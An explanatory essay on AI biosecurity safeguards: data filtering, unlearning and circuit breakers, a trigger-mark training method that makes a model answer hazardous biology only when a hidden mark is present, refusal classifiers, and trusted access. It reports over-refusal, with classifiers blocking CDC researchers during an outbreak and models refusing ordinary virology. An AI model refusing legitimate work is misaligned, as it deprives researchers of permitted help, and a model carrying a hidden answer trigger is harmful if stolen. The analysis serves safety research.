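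That reply leaves out explaining and troubleshooting, which a search engine doesn't do. But the experiment does not show that a filtered model can do them either. The questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson who had the abstract, so a model only had to read it. Explaining a difficult paper, or noticing that it omits a step, takes background knowledge, some of which the filter may have removed. Nobody appears to have tested whether a filtered model can give this kind of help, which a novice would need most.

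Filtering works well on precise facts because they tend to appear in a small share of documents. It works less well on general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Facts that many harmless documents imply are harder to remove, as the experiment with the unnamed city showed. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false biology by training them on altered versions of the hazardous documents. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology made them better at guessing.

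These models had 6.9 billion parameters, handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. Larger models may infer more from the text that the filter leaves in. Several leading developers have said they filter harmful content out of their training text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of 2025, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

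### Removing or marking what a model has learned

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, adjusts the model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues found that this complemented filtering, because it stopped models from using dangerous text supplied in the prompt. But the effect wore off quickly with further training, even on harmless articles, and companies routinely train models further to adapt them to their own work. No combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack.

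Unlearning can also damage related knowledge, since vaccine research and weapons work share much of their biology. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose keeping the knowledge and controlling when the model expresses it. In their method, Token Inoculation, they first continued training an existing model on biology documents, placing a special mark before each sentence that a program scored as hazardous, about 40 per cent of the sentences. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the mark was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company serving the model to customers never adds the mark, so the model refuses these questions, even if users type the mark themselves.

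The table compares four versions of one 14-billion-parameter model. The first two columns come from multiple-choice tests. For the last two, the models wrote their own answers, and other language models judged them.

| Version | Hazardous questions right | General and biology questions right | Ordinary virology questions refused | Hazardous questions answered with usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
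| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 30.1% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| Unlearning (a method called RMU) | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0% | 13.8% |

Blind guessing would score 25 per cent on the hazardous questions, so the scores in the first column barely distinguish Token Inoculation from unlearning. The difference is clearer in the written answers, where the marked model refused 88 per cent of the hazardous questions, while the unlearned model refused almost none and got 91 per cent wrong. A wrong answer can still contain correct and dangerous details. On the 142 questions whose right answers were themselves usable, the judges found such details in 38.7 per cent of the unlearned model's answers and 8.5 per cent of the marked model's.

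Ordinary refusal training still let the least through. Lee and colleagues rank Token Inoculation first because their overall score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average, of the share of hazardous accuracy removed and the share of virology accuracy kept. For the written answers,

2 × 0.88 × 0.86 ÷ (0.88 + 0.86) ≈ 0.87,

against 0.76 for refusal training. This gives equal weight to safety and usefulness. Someone who thought one leaked answer worse than a hundred refusals would choose the other method. A virologist might want neither, since even the marked model refused three in ten ordinary questions about viruses. The written test also used only one training run for each method, so small differences in it mean little.

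Lee and colleagues then varied the share of marked answers that were correct, from 30 to 100 per cent. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs). This makes sense, because knowing what the answer could be used for makes a dangerous question easier to recognise.

O'Brien and colleagues want to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model, while Lee and colleagues want the model to contain it but withhold it. Which approach is better depends on who has the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps them on its own servers, and say that their threat model excludes anyone who has them. Thieves who copied a marked model would have one that had been trained to answer 2,000 hazardous questions.

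### Refusals and blocked answers

Most of the safeguards that users notice take effect when they make a request. The developer trains the model to decline some requests, and a separate classifier may check the question, the answer or both. Anthropic built one such classifier for nuclear conversations. Determined users can sometimes get around these safeguards.

When Claude Fable 5 gets a question about sensitive biology, Anthropic has a less capable model answer it and tells the user, according to Fortune (2026). At launch, the company also weakened answers to some questions about AI research without telling anyone, and critics objected. Secretly weakening answers about biology would be worse. It might give an attacker less useful information, but a vaccine researcher could unknowingly base an experiment on a bad answer.

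Developers also tend to set a classifier's threshold cautiously at first. IntuitionLabs, a software company that works for drug makers, reports that an update in August 2026 cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by roughly 85 per cent. If people kept asking similar questions, then for every question Anthropic still diverts, it had been diverting about six others that it now considers acceptable. Anthropic may have improved the classifier, accepted more risk, or both, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

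No US law requires AI companies to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models or away from users. In *Anthropic report*, an analysis of the company's September misuse cases, Gounder (2026) notes that Anthropic blocked the conversations voluntarily. A competitor could block less and attract customers annoyed by Anthropic's restrictions.

### The hantavirus case

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Claude's restrictions had interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. According to Digital Trends, they were trying to work with information about a pathogen, and *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the case. Neither account specifies the model, the questions or the length of the delay.

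They may have been working on the Andes hantavirus outbreak aboard a cruise ship that left Argentina on 1 April. By 12 May the outbreak had caused 11 confirmed or probable cases and three deaths, according to KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case* (2026).

The CDC has its own virologists and laboratories, so the delay may have done little harm. But few users have a more legitimate reason to ask about a deadly virus than the agency whose job is to stop it. An outbreak also suddenly prompts many legitimate questions about how one pathogen spreads and whom it kills, the same subjects a biological classifier screens for. The nuclear classifier made a similar mistake when nuclear weapons were in the news.

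Most of the harm from over-blocking goes unreported. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that some scientists fear tighter limits will hold back medicine, including drug discovery. As a hypothetical example, if blocked questions took an hour a week from each of 10,000 biologists, they would lose about 500,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 250 people. That loss would be worth accepting if it prevented even a small chance of a pandemic, but hard to justify if an attacker could get the same answers from another model.

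### Trusted access

Developers can avoid some of this drawback by checking who the user is. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, but only people in the company's trusted access programmes can use Mythos, whose safeguards allow more biology and cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version that is available to vetted organisations. Life scientists can also apply for access through a verification programme. IntuitionLabs described that programme as invitation-only at the time of Mythos 5.1, so it may have become slightly more open.

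OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company says it considers "a range of governance and safety indicators" when choosing institutions, including biosafety and security controls. It also admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

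These arrangements suit large, established institutions. A student, an independent scientist or a new company may have nobody to vouch for them. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan for academic and non-profit laboratories. Only a principal investigator (the scientist who runs a laboratory) or an equivalent can join, but they can then add their staff. Biologists and chemists on the plan get only the company's Opus models, because Fable blocks professional biology and drug development. Anthropic is setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models, and has enrolled the first participants.

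Foreign scientists may wait longer for access to these models. When the US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in the summer, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. Epidemics often begin outside the United States, and a hospital laboratory in Kinshasa that sees the first cases of a new disease is much less likely than a drug company in Boston to have a service agreement with OpenAI.

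Many scientists may hardly notice that they lack special access. Claude Science, a set of research tools that Anthropic launched in the summer, helps them read papers, analyse data and prepare manuscripts. It runs on generally available models, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). The people who lose the most are those who work on dangerous pathogens outside a recognised institution. This is also the group in which a company will find it hardest to tell a careful scientist from a dangerous one.

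Checking identity at scale is also difficult. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, Anthropic responded to the Commerce Department's June order by cutting off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The company can vet a few hundred institutions by hand, but not every person who opens the app.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests how to make access decisions less arbitrary. Developers would rate a tool's risk and set access to match. They would also have criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and methods for checking. NTI wants the criteria to be transparent and consistently applied. Common criteria would also spare a laboratory from proving its good faith separately to every company. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats this framework and the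 proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues as complementary, since the framework covers the tools and the proposal covers the data used to build them.

Even a good check of who someone is and where they work gives only weak evidence of what they intend. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax attacker, worked in a US biodefence laboratory and would presumably have passed. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases might also have passed. NTI's stronger argument is that managed access gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. Users who know that the company has their names and keeps records have reason to be careful, and investigators could start from those records.

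O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine filtering with trusted access. A company could train a model without the dual-use knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could access only when serving trusted users. Ordinary users couldn't trick the model into revealing the knowledge, because it would never have learned it. Specialists might find the model less useful than one trained on the whole subject, but the company could turn access to the database on or off in an afternoon without retraining the model.

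### How long a provider's control lasts

A company can block answers, check identities and withhold the mark only while it runs the model itself. For an open-weight model, the main safeguard left is filtering the training data. Every leading open-weight developer would have to do this, because an attacker needs only one model trained on unfiltered data.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the gap at six to twelve months, citing earlier work. The two estimates may be based on different methods, so they do not prove that the gap has narrowed.

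If the gap is four months for every ability, a provider controls a new ability for four months after its own model first has it. All the closed companies together therefore control only what models have learned to do in about the last four months. Four months may be long enough to repair software that a new model can attack, but it is far too short to build a vaccine factory or equip hospitals against a new disease.

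But the four-month gap is in general ability, which researchers estimate from many tests, most of them unrelated to weapons. Open-weight developers compete hard on programming and mathematics and may put less effort into laboratory biology, which would make the gap there longer. They could also lengthen it deliberately by filtering. The gap can vary a lot even between related tasks. In Anthropic's drone simulations, the open-weight Kimi K3 was far behind the best models at hitting a vehicle but close to them on the easiest level of releasing a load.

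The gap between open-weight and closed models also matters only if the skill an attacker needs is close to what current models can provide. If a novice mostly needs patient explanations of published biology, open-weight models may have been good enough for some time, and closed models' better explanations make little difference. If the task is beyond every current model, the gap does not matter yet. Open-weight models already outscore experts on SecureBio's virology questions, though that is only a written test.

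In subjects that closed models block, such as biology, an ordinary user may get the best help from an open-weight model. Fable is far more capable than most open-weight models, but it won't answer professional biology questions, and Anthropic substitutes a weaker model for users without special access. This affects both someone planning an attack and a CDC researcher in a hurry. It also means that each further restriction on closed models protects the public less as open-weight models improve.

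### The case for open weights

O'Brien and colleagues, who set out to make open-weight models safer, list transparency, research and a wider distribution of power among the benefits of such models. For example, they released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could check the results and study how a model behaves when it lacks knowledge of a subject. Lee and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft. Both studies required changing the models themselves, which outside researchers could hardly have done through a company's chat window.

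Open weights also make users less dependent on the provider. The shutdown in June cut off Anthropic's customers in every country over an American dispute about software security. A health ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not face that risk. It also need not send patients' records abroad or ask a foreign company whether the ministry's scientists count as legitimate. The history of cryptography also supports the case for open weights, since officials spent decades restricting knowledge that turned out to do more good in general use.

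The spread of biological weapons skills gives nobody the kind of protection that encryption gave the people who adopted it. Most of the benefits of open models have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their measured general abilities, so a developer could probably leave out the riskiest biology and still give hospitals, programmers and safety researchers nearly everything they want. Virologists would lose the most, but they are also the users a trusted access programme can most easily identify.
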